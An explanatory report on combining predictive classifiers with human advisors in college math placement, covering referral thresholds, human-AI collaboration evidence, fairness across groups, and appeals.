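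After four years, the students with trained advisors had earned about six more credits than the others, and their average GPA was 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher (presumably percentage points). In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) then asked how much the advisors had contributed that an algorithm could not.

The advising records were unusually good. Five advisors, usually three at a time, held 5,269 meetings with these students. For each meeting, they marked which of 20 listed actions they had taken, such as correcting a schedule or referring the student to career counseling. They also wrote 1,888 comments.

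The researchers counted an advisor's action as expert if it met three conditions: it helped the student, the advisor chose it because of something the algorithm didn't know, and it helped more because of that fact. For example, one advisor built a schedule with classrooms close together for a student whose health condition made long walks difficult. The schedule would meet all three conditions if it helped the student do well. Recommending the same easy course to everyone would not meet them, even if everyone got an A.

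The researchers looked for such actions using a test adapted from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). That paper applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and found that the physicians seemed to use information that a standard screening tool lacked.

The test pairs students whose records look nearly the same. Suppose an advisor helped only one student in a pair develop a degree plan. If that choice reflected nothing beyond the records and had no effect, swapping which student is recorded as having been helped should not systematically change how closely the choice is associated with later results. Software makes such swaps at random across many pairs and repeats the process many times. If the association is stronger in the real data than in nearly all of the shuffled versions, the advisor's action is linked to results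 in a way that the records can't explain.

After cleaning the data, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of the 20 actions passed.

| Advisor's action | Students who received it were more likely to |
|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Have a GPA of 3.5 or more that term |
| Recommend a schedule | Return the next term |
| Tell the student to make an appointment | Have a GPA below 3.5 that term |
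| Correct the schedule | Have a GPA below 3.5 that term |
| Warn about progress toward the degree | Have a GPA below 3.5 that term |

The last three don't necessarily mean that the advice did harm. An advisor who spots trouble early will give more help to students who are about to do badly, so even useful help can be associated with poor grades.

These five types of action made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that advisors logged for these students, or 67%, which is where the study gets its estimate that "2 out of 3" of the advisors' interventions were plausibly expert. The test works on types of action, so once schedule corrections passed, all of them counted, including routine ones. Two of the five types passed with a corrected p-value of 0.04995, just under the limit of 0.05. But the test has trouble detecting expertise in rare actions, so some of the 15 types that failed may also involve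 expertise.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't establish expertise, because advisors who target help skillfully and advisors who don't can produce identical records. For example, students who ask for help with next term's schedule are usually planning to come back, so recommending a schedule could be linked with returning even if the advice did nothing.

The researchers therefore also read the comments. In some, advisors showed judgment about mathematics courses. One advisor supported a student who was uncomfortable in a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. Another student wanted a "break" from mathematics, but the advisor pressed them to take the course because they needed the credits. A formula with only these students' records would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

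Much of the other information was less subtle. In comments on four of the five actions, the researchers identified about 240 reasons for acting. Low engagement, such as failing to make or keep an appointment, accounted for 109 of them, while personal circumstances accounted for only eight. An appointment system could report a missed meeting without an advisor's help.

The comparison also favored the advisors. The researchers did not have the risk scores the advisors saw, so they paired students on what the university knew at enrollment, such as high school GPA and test scores. A good risk model would also use students' college grades. Some of the knowledge that advisors seemed to have and algorithms lacked may therefore just have been the previous term's grades.

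The trial also does not show that scores plus discretion caused the gains, because it compared a whole program with ordinary advising. The trained advisors had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number. None of the other ten institutions had significant gains. The trial's evaluators attributed this partly to difficulty implementing the program, and many of those institutions could not keep caseloads that low.

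For placement, the results are encouraging but limited. Georgia State's advisors met each student about ten times over four years. Ruth's advisor meets her once, before she has missed an appointment or failed an exam, so most of the signs that Georgia State's advisors relied on don't exist yet. The advisor can still find out about the fever, the missing credit and the nursing program, and those are probably the best reasons to hold the meeting.

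### Following the number too much or too little

An advisor who knows something useful can still lower accuracy by overriding the classifier in the wrong cases. Experiments suggest that this happens often. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

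When people were better than the AI, combining the two outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

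Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyze 420 more recent papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that tested the AI by itself. This update covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so the older analysis is closer to course placement, although it is three years more out of date.

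A classifier's advice can make an advisor more accurate than she is alone but still less accurate than the classifier. Suppose the two disagree about 100 students, and the classifier is right about 60 of them and the advisor about the other 40. If she follows the classifier in 70% of these cases but cannot tell when it is right, she gets 54 right on average, which is more than the 40 she gets alone but fewer than the 60 she would get by always following it.

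Two errors keep her below 60. Over-reliance means following a prediction when the available evidence shows it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one when the evidence supports it. The college wants selective reliance, where she follows the classifier mostly when it is right. If she followed it 85% of the time when it was right and only 45% of the time when it was wrong, she would get 73 right and beat them both.

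Judging an advisor's reliance on the prediction by results alone would be unfair. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) proposes comparing a decision-maker with a perfectly rational person who had the same information at the time. By that standard, an advisor who accepts a 64% chance of passing has not over-relied on the prediction just because the student later fails, since more than a third of such students fail even when everyone does their job well.

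Professionals are sometimes selective about when they override an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Follow-up scans were more likely to support them when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported than when they dismissed one that it had. They were apparently better at catching missed clots than false alarms. Advisors might likewise be better at correcting placements that are too low than ones that are too high, or the reverse.

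Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite mixed evidence on whether people correct an algorithm's errors. In one study, child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was displayed incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In another, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

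Their own experiment is the closest to a college advisor's situation. It covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models' scores were far apart.

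That could be good judgment, since the differences between the models were arbitrary. It could also mean that officers paid little attention to any score. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every officer saw a score. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the models predicted only whether their office would admit someone, which they could judge for themselves. Ruth's advisor has much less information and needs the prediction more. But if advisors responded as weakly as the officers did, the hybrid design would differ little from ordinary advising.

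Which pattern placement would follow depends on whether advisors or classifiers predict grades better, which no placement trial has tested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes a long line of research in which statistical predictions usually matched or beat those of experts. If the same holds for placement, a probability would probably help advisors, while advisors would make a good classifier less accurate unless they were selective about overriding it. But placement models are weak predictors, which leaves advisors more room to improve on them. Accuracy is also only part of the aim, because it doesn't measure how much a student gains from starting in a higher-level course.

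### Race and unequal errors

A probability can also introduce bias into the advising meeting. Schechtman and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news organization, which found that many universities were using risk models with race among the predictors. Such models could lead advisors to steer minority students toward easier majors. In placement, an advisor could similarly steer a student toward an easier mathematics course without knowing that the model had lowered the student's probability because of her race.

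Models can also make more mistakes about some groups than others. Gándara and colleagues (2024) found that models of degree completion wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white and Asian students. In a placement meeting, such an error would give an advisor a reason to recommend the remedial course to a student who would have passed the harder one.

Georgia State excludes race and ethnicity from all its early warning systems, the Ontario display used no demographic data, and the New York formulas used no protected characteristics. Leaving race out does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs can be related to it. Lee and colleagues report that at the university in their experiment, removing race from models that ranked applicants made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. Those models predicted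 admission, so the result may not apply to models that predict course grades. A college should therefore check error rates for each group whether or not its model uses race.

Advisors can reduce or increase the inequality in a classifier's errors between groups of students. Suppose that, among students who would pass, a classifier wrongly gives a low probability to 20 of every 100 in one group and 10 of every 100 in another. If advisors correct half of the errors in each group, 10 and 5 remain, and the gap is halved. If they correct 40% in the first group and 80% in the second, 12 and 2 remain. The gap is still 10, but a student in the first group is now six times as likely as one in the second to be affected by an error, up from twice as likely.

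In other fields, human discretion has both narrowed and widened racial gaps. Lee and colleagues describe a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. Workers using their own judgment reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores overrode them to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A college can find out whether its advisors narrow or widen such gaps only if it records each student's probability, final placement and group.

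### What to put on the screen

A college has to choose whether to show the advisor a probability or a broader band, whether to give reasons for it, and whether the advisor should commit to a view before seeing it. No trial seems to have compared these options among placement advisors, so the evidence is indirect.

The Ontario display is the closest there is to a test of giving advisors probabilities. It predicted whether a student would stay at the university, not whether they would pass a course. Each dot on a chart stood for one possible set of grades, and its position showed the chance of success. Advisors could change the planned courses and rerun the prediction, and three of the four tried different combinations. A researcher had to help early on in six of the ten meetings. All four advisors said they would use such a system, but there was no comparison group, so the study can't show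 that they gave better advice.

The admissions officers saw bands. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, had proposed sorting applicants into ten equal groups by predicted chance of admission, without showing officers the individual probabilities. A band avoids suggesting that 64% is meaningfully different from 61%. But ten bands are still too fine if two equally good models put most applicants in different bands. A band's edge at 60% could also easily become a new cut score. For placement, a band should at least indicate the chance of passing, because "seventh out of ten" gives a student's rank without showing whether students at that rank usually pass.

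Perhaps the fairest display is a rounded probability with a plain statement of its uncertainty, such as "about 65%, based on 80 similar students". The advisor would then at least see when an estimate was based on only 12 students.

The evidence on explanations has shifted slightly. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, but this was an exploratory result about generative AI. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance and may have increased it.

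Reasons also show the advisor what the probability already includes. If she sees "Based on test score, GPA, years since high school and diploma type", she knows not to count the GPA again. She can also notice a GPA of zero caused by a failed transcript import. A list of inputs is better for these purposes than a persuasive paragraph about why a student is likely to succeed.

The list also suggests dividing the work between the classifier and the advisor. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task, though that finding is exploratory too. The classifier could estimate Ruth's chances from her record, and the advisor could ask only about what the record leaves out. The form would have fields for illness on test day, missing credits, working hours and the mathematics Ruth's program requires, but no field for an opinion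 of the test score.

Recording the advisor's own judgment first should protect it from the classifier's influence, but it could also make her reluctant to change her mind. The ChatBench workers answered before they saw the AI's response, and when they disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer only about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues estimated that a rule weighing the two signals properly would have followed GPT-4o in about 92% of these cases and raised accuracy from 85% to nearly 88%. No workers in the data saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing early caused the reluctance. With the weaker Llama, the same rule did slightly worse than the workers, perhaps because they could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes.

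Recording both judgments would still let the college check later whether advisors' changes of mind tended to be right.

A final question is whether Ruth should see the number. The Ontario team avoided definite predictions because they might discourage students, and cited research in which students with direct access to a course-planning tool with information on likely outcomes ended up with lower GPAs. Only one of the four advisors turned the screen toward the student. But Ruth can hardly share in a decision based on a number she isn't allowed to know. Her advisor could tell her that about two in three students with records like hers pass, and then ask what might make her different.

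## Algorithm-primary design: automatic placement with referral of uncertain cases

The hybrid design requires 333 hours of meetings, many of which probably end in the placement the classifier would have given anyway. The algorithm-primary design saves time by referring students to advisors only when the classifier is unsure. If that is one student in five, the meetings take 67 hours. The saving is worthwhile only if the classifier's confident placements are mostly right and advisors place the referred students better than the classifier would.

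### From probability to appeal

Suppose a college uses the 70% confidence threshold that Allagan and colleagues suggest. Omar has an 85% chance of passing college-level mathematics, so the software places him in the course and sends him a notice the same day. It places Dana, who has a 22% chance, in the remedial course just as quickly. Ruth has a 64% chance, so the software sends her a notice that her placement is pending and offers her an appointment with an advisor. Omar and Dana will discuss their placements with an advisor only if they appeal.

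The second threshold, the 0.6 that separates the two courses, no longer affects automatic placements. Everyone above 70% is above it, everyone below 30% is below it, and everyone in between goes to an advisor. It only determines which course the advisor sees as the classifier's proposal. A faculty committee could therefore move it anywhere between 30% and 70% without changing any automatic placement.

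Ruth also has to wait. If the convenient sections fill up before her appointment, the referral leaves her with a less convenient schedule even if the advisor agrees with the classifier.

### Automatic placement at Rowan University

*Automating Freshman Course Placement and Registration* (Vijayakumar, Alapati and Varadaraju, 2026) describes an automatic placement system at Rowan University in New Jersey that handles more than 3,500 incoming students. The system pulls test scores, transfer credits and program codes from the student records system every night, applies over 30 placement rules, and registers students for their courses. For example, students in science and engineering programs need a higher SAT mathematics score, such as 620, to skip the placement test.

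When the system can't complete a registration, it flags the student for an advisor with a code such as "Section Full" or "Schedule Conflict". It also raises alerts when a student's test scores conflict with her transfer credits or when she changes her major. Advisors can override its placements, and logs record which rules it applied.

Unlike the algorithm-primary design, Rowan's system uses fixed rules and does not estimate how likely a student is to pass. It automatically treats a student who scores just below a cutoff the same as one who scores far below it. Most of the flags concern full sections and timetables rather than doubt about the right course.

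The university estimates that the system saves 350 staff hours a year, or about six minutes per student. Staff recorded how long each task took in 2020 and compared that with the automated process. But Vijayakumar and colleagues put the old workload at just over 350 hours, so the estimate seems to allow little or no time for resolving flagged cases, holding weekly meetings and reviewing the rules each year.

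They also report more accurate placements. Staff checked this by comparing the system's output with what the rules should have produced. That is a good test of the software, but it can't show whether the rules put students in the right courses. The report has no data on grades, completion or graduation. It shows that a university can automate placement and still send exceptions to people, but it provides no evidence about referring students whose classifier predictions are uncertain.

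### Where to set the threshold

A college can derive a referral threshold from three quantities: how often the classifier is wrong about students like this one, how often the advisor is, and how much a consultation costs compared with a misplacement. If the software places the student, the expected cost is

classifier's error probability × cost of a misplacement.

If an advisor decides, it is

advisor's error probability × cost of a misplacement + cost of the consultation.

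Referral is better when the second amount is smaller. Dividing both by the cost of a misplacement gives the rule: refer when

classifier's error probability > advisor's error probability + (consultation cost / misplacement cost).

The simplest version is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. It assigns every rejected case the same penalty, as if a perfect but expensive expert dealt with it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove the more general rule in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) for two classifiers used in sequence, where the second may also be wrong. The same reasoning applies when a person replaces the second classifier.

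With a 70% confidence threshold, the classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong at the point of referral. If the advisor is always right, this threshold is optimal only if a consultation is 30% as bad as a misplacement, so that about three consultations are as bad as placing one student in the wrong course.

That seems far too high a cost for a meeting. If 20 minutes of an advisor's time costs $15 and a misplacement costs the student and the college $500 together, the meeting costs 3% as much as the misplacement. A college with perfect advisors should then refer every student below 97% confidence, which is close to the hybrid design. With the same costs, 70% is the right threshold if advisors are wrong about 27% of the students near it. If they are wrong about 40%, the threshold falls to 57%, and Ruth should not be referred. The right threshold therefore depends mostly on how accurate advisors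 are with uncertain cases, which a college rarely knows.

Many colleges will instead refer as many students as their advisors have time to see. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, limiting the share of referrals has the same effect as some fixed penalty per referral. A college that halves referrals in a busy August has in effect raised that penalty, whether or not it meant to.

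#### When underplacement and overplacement cost different amounts

The rule so far treats both kinds of misplacement as equally bad. If they are not, a college needs two thresholds. Let p be a student's chance of passing the college-level course, and suppose again that the advisor is perfect. Placing her in that course risks overplacement, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of overplacement. Placing her in the remedial course has an expected cost of p × the cost of underplacement. She should see an advisor when both amounts exceed the cost of a consultation, which happens when

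consultation cost / underplacement cost < p < 1 − consultation cost / overplacement cost.

If a consultation costs 30 and each kind of error costs 100, the band runs from 30% to 70%, as before. If underplacement costs 200, the band runs from 15% to 70%. Dana, at 22%, now sees an advisor, while Omar's placement doesn't change. The New York formulas harmed the students they moved down, so a wider band on the low side seems sensible, but a single rule of "below 70% confidence" can't produce one.

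The probabilities also have to be accurate enough near the thresholds, where an error can change who gets a meeting. They don't need to be exact elsewhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where any probability above 80% leads to the same decision, whether it is 88% or 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

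A college could choose its two thresholds by trying different pairs on past students and adding up the costs. This works better for the upper threshold, because selective labels leave few results for setting the lower one.

### What happens to 1,000 students

Suppose the classifier places 800 of 1,000 students automatically, with an average confidence of 90%, and refers the other 200, with an average confidence of 60%. If its probabilities are calibrated, it misplaces 80 of the 800 and would misplace 80 of the 200 if it placed them too. The table compares leaving the 200 to the classifier with sending them to advisors who are wrong 30% or 45% of the time.

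| | Students | Errors, classifier alone | Errors, advisors wrong 30% | Errors, advisors wrong 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed automatically | 800 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 140 | 170 |

The better advisors prevent 20 errors in 67 hours, or one every 3.3 hours. With the costs assumed above, preventing a $500 misplacement costs $150. The worse advisors take just as long and add 10 errors. Even perfect advisors would leave 80 errors, because they never see the 800 students the classifier was confident about.

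If the classifier is overconfident and right about only 80% of those 800, the unseen errors double to 160, and the total with the better advisors is 220. The referral process would look no different, since the same 200 students would still come in for appointments.

The college would notice some of the difference. Suppose 500 of the 800 students went into the college-level course. About 50 of them would fail at 90% accuracy and about 100 at 80%, a difference that should be obvious by the end of term. The other 300 would be in the remedial course, and the college would have no record of whether 30 or 60 of them were underplaced. An overconfident classifier can therefore keep underplacing students for years after the college has corrected its overplacements.

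### Are people better at the cases a model finds hard?

In an experiment on lie detection, people could not settle what a model couldn't, although the argument for referral assumes they can. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the coming week, some true and some made up. A random forest trained on most of the statements correctly classified about 69% of the rest. They then asked 586 participants to judge the same statements, and an average of three people rated each statement in each condition.

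People who judged the statements without help were right 50% of the time. Those who saw the model's probability on a slider and could move it freely were right 51% of the time. When people could move the slider by at most 10 points, accuracy was 67%. People who were free to overrule the model recognized 76% of the true statements but only 25% of the false ones, because they tended to believe what they read.

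The 180 statements to which the model gave a probability between 40% and 60% are the closest match to cases that would be referred. The model was right about 62% of these, people without help about 53%, and people who could overrule it about 55%. If the researchers had sent all 180 to unaided people and left the rest to the model, overall accuracy would have fallen from 69% to about 64%. These samples are small. People who could overrule the model did better than it on the 27 statements nearest to 50%, but that is too few to be strong evidence.

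Lie detection is unusually hard for people, who generally do no better than chance. The judges also knew nothing about the writers, so they could not tell whether a plan was out of character. An advisor, by contrast, can ask Ruth questions. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about referring a case to someone who has only the same record as the algorithm.

#### How much an advisor has to learn

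*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model may be uncertain because its inputs lack facts it needs. This is probably the reason for many placement referrals, and an advisor can help if she finds out the missing facts.

The fact has to be quite informative, though. Take students with a 60% chance of passing, and suppose that half of them work long hours. If the chances are really 50% for those who work long hours and 70% for the rest, knowing about the job doesn't reduce errors, because placing the first group in the remedial course is wrong as often as placing it in the college-level course. If the chances are 40% and 80%, an advisor who places the first group in the remedial course and the second in the college-level one is wrong 40% and 20% of the time, or 30% on average. So the better advisors in the example above need to discover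 a fact that doubles a student's chance of passing, and to do so for every student in a 20-minute meeting. Some facts are that strong, such as a test taken with a fever or a missing algebra credit, but most students won't have one.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, make a related point about loans and reoffending. In both, as in course placement, the model predicts an event that has not happened yet, so the person who takes over an uncertain case can't observe the outcome either.

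Evidence also conflicts on whether the advisor should see the classifier's estimate for a student it has referred. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show it with a warning that it is uncertain, although they say it isn't clear that this improves decisions. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, cite an analysis of healthcare by Dai and Singh in which not using AI sometimes worked better for patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty was highest. In placement, a 64% estimate from a calibrated classifier is still informative, so hiding it would remove a reasonable starting point. Showing the probability without the proposed course might be a good compromise, because the advisor would then see that the decision is close.

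#### Danish admissions

The closest large comparison of models with human judgment in higher education comes from Denmark, where applicants compete for places in specific degree programs. Each program ranks applicants by high school GPA. Applicants can also ask for a second ranking, in which staff assess material such as essays, CVs and work experience. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) trained models on students from 2006 to 2016 to predict who would complete their degree, and tested them on students from 2017.

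They then asked what would have happened if every program had admitted 10% fewer students. A good ranking would put students who later drop out at the bottom, so a low graduation rate in the bottom tenth is a sign of a good ranking. The models in the table used only students' grades and the program they entered. The transformer is a type of neural network used in language models.

| How students were admitted | Students in the bottom tenth | Graduated: existing ranking | Graduated: logistic regression | Graduated: transformer |
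|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school GPA | 3,470 | 55.4% | 45.6% | 42.2% |
| Human assessment | 555 | 64.5% | 58.0% | 54.8% |

The models did better than the staff, even though only the staff had essays and CVs. Ranking by GPA and program put a graduate above a dropout 64.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for logistic regression and 69.6% for the transformer. Logistic regression therefore achieved most of the gain over GPA and program.

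This is evidence against assuming that extra material makes people better judges. It is weaker evidence about referral, because the staff assessed applicants who had chosen to apply that way, not those whose outcomes a model was uncertain about. The staff may also have considered more than the likelihood of graduating. The comparison between their ranking and the logistic regression rests on a difference of 36 graduates. The Danish staff also didn't ask students in person what was missing from their records, which is the main thing a placement advisor can do.

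Nielsen and colleagues also estimated what human oversight of such a model would cost. Of the $16.6 million in annual running costs, $15.6 million is the value of graduates lost when people override the model. The $15.6 million assumes that overrides would remove 18% of the model's benefit, a number taken from a study of bail decisions, and the researchers call it very uncertain.

### Models that learn when to refer

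A confidence threshold depends only on the classifier's confidence, so it can refer the wrong students to an advisor who is better with some than with others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that such a threshold is good enough when the second decision-maker is equally likely to be wrong about every case, but can fail when the second decision-maker is a specialist. Suppose an advisor is excellent at judging students who return after military service but no better than chance with recent graduates. The college should refer the veterans even when the classifier is 75% confident, and leave the recent graduates to the classifier even when it is only 60% confident.

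Referring uncertain cases can also waste time on cases that nobody could decide. If some students' results depend mostly on luck, such as which instructor they get, the classifier's predictions for them will be uncertain, and the advisor will be unsure too.

Learning to defer is a family of methods that build the advisor's strengths into the model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the model is a classifier with one extra output, so a placement model would choose among "remedial", "college-level" and "refer". The training data include the expert's decision on each past case. Training always rewards the model for the right answer, and also rewards it for referring a case if the expert got that case right. The model therefore learns to refer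 the cases that the expert is more likely than the model to get right.

Training both parts together can also improve the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of people whom a simple model can't classify well at the same time. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the model should leave that group to her and concentrate on the smaller one. A model trained without regard to the expert would compromise between the groups and do badly on both. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) finds that with several experts, the best rule is to follow whichever expert or model is most likely to be right. A college might send students with foreign transcripts to its international office and the rest to the mathematics department.

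Few colleges could train such a model today. They would need advisors' own decisions about hundreds of past students, made without seeing the results, and the grades those students later earned. A small college with two advisors would also have to start again when one of them left. For most colleges, a few written rules about which students advisors know best would provide much of the benefit.

These methods usually assume that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested this with 226 people, who each sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When half of the pictures showed smooth galaxies, people got 72% of the smooth ones right. That figure was 62% when nine in ten pictures showed smooth galaxies, and 79% when one in ten did. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect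 a mixture, so after a long run of the same answer they begin to doubt themselves and switch.

An advisor might do the same if nearly every referred student belonged in the college-level course. With a calibrated classifier and a band from 30% to 70%, the mix can't be more lopsided than 70 to 30, so the effect should be milder. It could become stronger if the classifier is badly calibrated or the band is uneven. Telling advisors what mix to expect, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, takes little effort.

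### Unusual students and confident errors

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where similar people had different results, from novel ones, where the training data contain nobody similar. A confidence threshold identifies ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones, because a model may assign a high probability to its prediction for someone unlike anyone in the training data.

Adults returning to college are a good example. In the typical New York mathematics formula, each year since high school adds 2 percentage points to the predicted chance of passing. That may be reasonable for students who left school within the past few years. But someone with Ruth's record who left school 20 years ago instead of two would get 36 points more, raising her predicted chance from 64% to 100%. She would be placed directly in the college-level course with the highest possible confidence, even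 though she may not have solved an equation since she was 18. A random forest would make a different mistake. It can't extend a trend beyond its training data, so it would treat her like the students with the longest gaps in that data, who may have been out of school for only six years.

Foreign transcripts can cause errors in the other direction. In Germany, 1.0 is the top grade. If someone enters an excellent German average of 1.3 as an American GPA, the classifier rates the student among the weakest in the intake and recommends the remedial course with high confidence.

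Missing grades are harder to spot because software often fills them in. In the Danish study, the logistic regression replaced each missing value with the median, the middle value among other students. This method is common and often sensible, but it gives a student with no transcript the record of an average student, so her predicted chance looks as trustworthy as anyone else's.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) raises a similar problem with automated job interviews, where an incomplete answer may support neither a good nor a bad rating. Its remedy is to set explicit requirements that the evidence must meet before the system may act. A college can do this with a short list of checks that run before the classifier. It would refer any student who

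- has no high school GPA on record, or one from another grading system;
- has been out of school for longer than nearly all of the students in the training data;
- has a test score and a transcript that point in clearly different directions.

Rowan's alerts for conflicts between test scores and transfer credits work much like the last of these. If such checks flagged 80 of the 800 students in the example, they would add 27 hours of meetings. These meetings would likely be among the more useful ones, because an advisor can settle such cases by reading a document or asking a question.

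A classifier may also become less accurate for a whole intake without becoming less confident, for example if high schools change how they grade or a college rewrites its algebra course. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that systems may fail to refer cases when the underlying model is unreliable, so it recommends checking the referral rate. After a major curriculum change, a college should be more worried by a steady referral rate than by a sudden rise.

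### Referral and unequal treatment

Referral can raise a classifier's average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it skipped the half of the cases it was least confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model skipped more cases.

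This happens when a model has learned a shortcut that works for most people. One of the models was built to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Most patients with fluid have a chest tube, so the model could learn to detect tubes instead, and it would confidently miss patients who had not yet been treated with one. In placement, the typical New York formula subtracts 19 percentage points for having an equivalency certificate instead of a diploma. That may be right on average, but it could produce a confident remedial placement for an electrician who left school at 16 and has used trigonometry ever since.

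Jones and colleagues found that letting models skip cases improved accuracy for every group when the models had been trained to be about equally accurate across groups. A college should therefore compare its classifier's accuracy across groups before adding a referral step. In Denmark, Nielsen and colleagues found that their models' error rates differed by group. These differences generally disadvantaged groups that had historically been worse off, but they also disadvantaged men relative to women.

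More recent work has focused on groups that a system refers too often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that small groups provide less data, which lowers a model's confidence, so a confidence threshold refers their members most often. Sargeant and colleagues describe the result as two tracks in which some people get a quick and consistent decision and others wait longer for one that depends on who handles their file.

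Both problems can occur at the same college. A classifier that can identify a small group from its inputs may have low confidence in its predictions for that group and refer nearly all of its members, while one that can't will score them like everyone else and make high-confidence errors. Referral isn't necessarily bad for students in placement. Referred students get better service than the rest if advisors are good and appointments are quick, but they get whatever sections are left if appointments take two weeks.

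Delay can also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid. A department under pressure to raise its pass rate could widen the referral band, knowing that some students will give up before their appointment. Ordinary fairness tests would miss this. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that fairness benchmarks in medical imaging leave out referral and workload, and a college could easily do the same by checking only the classifier's predictions. The college also needs to know how many students in each group it refers, how long they wait and how many of them register.

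### Keeping advisors in practice

Under this design, advisors rarely see ordinary students. In the example, they meet 200 students a year, nearly all of them close calls, and often never learn how those students did. After a few years, advisors may lose their sense of what a typical passing student looks like, and new advisors may never develop one. No placement study has measured this loss of skill, but it would matter most when the classifier fails and the college needs advisors to place every student.

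One remedy is to add a random sample of confident cases to the advisors' list without marking them. A 5% sample of the 800 would add 40 meetings, or about 13 hours. Advisors would keep seeing both strong and weak students, and the college would get a small independent check on placements that nobody else reviews. Sending advisors their students' grades at the end of each term would also help and take almost no time.

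### Appeals

For students like Dana, whom the software places automatically, an appeal is the only way to reach a person. Where the law gives students a right to human review, the appeal may also be how the college provides that review. But an appeal corrects an error only if the student suspects one and knows how to appeal.

Overplaced students rarely have a reason to appeal, since they have been told they are ready for the harder course. Underplaced students do have a reason, but many will believe the result. Suppose the classifier wrongly puts 30 students in the remedial course, and half of them have a parent who went to college. If 40% of that half appeal and 10% of the others do, the college receives six appeals from the first group and one or two from the second. Even if it grants every appeal, at least 22 of the 30 stay in the remedial course, and most of them are students whose parents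 did not go to college and know less about how it works.

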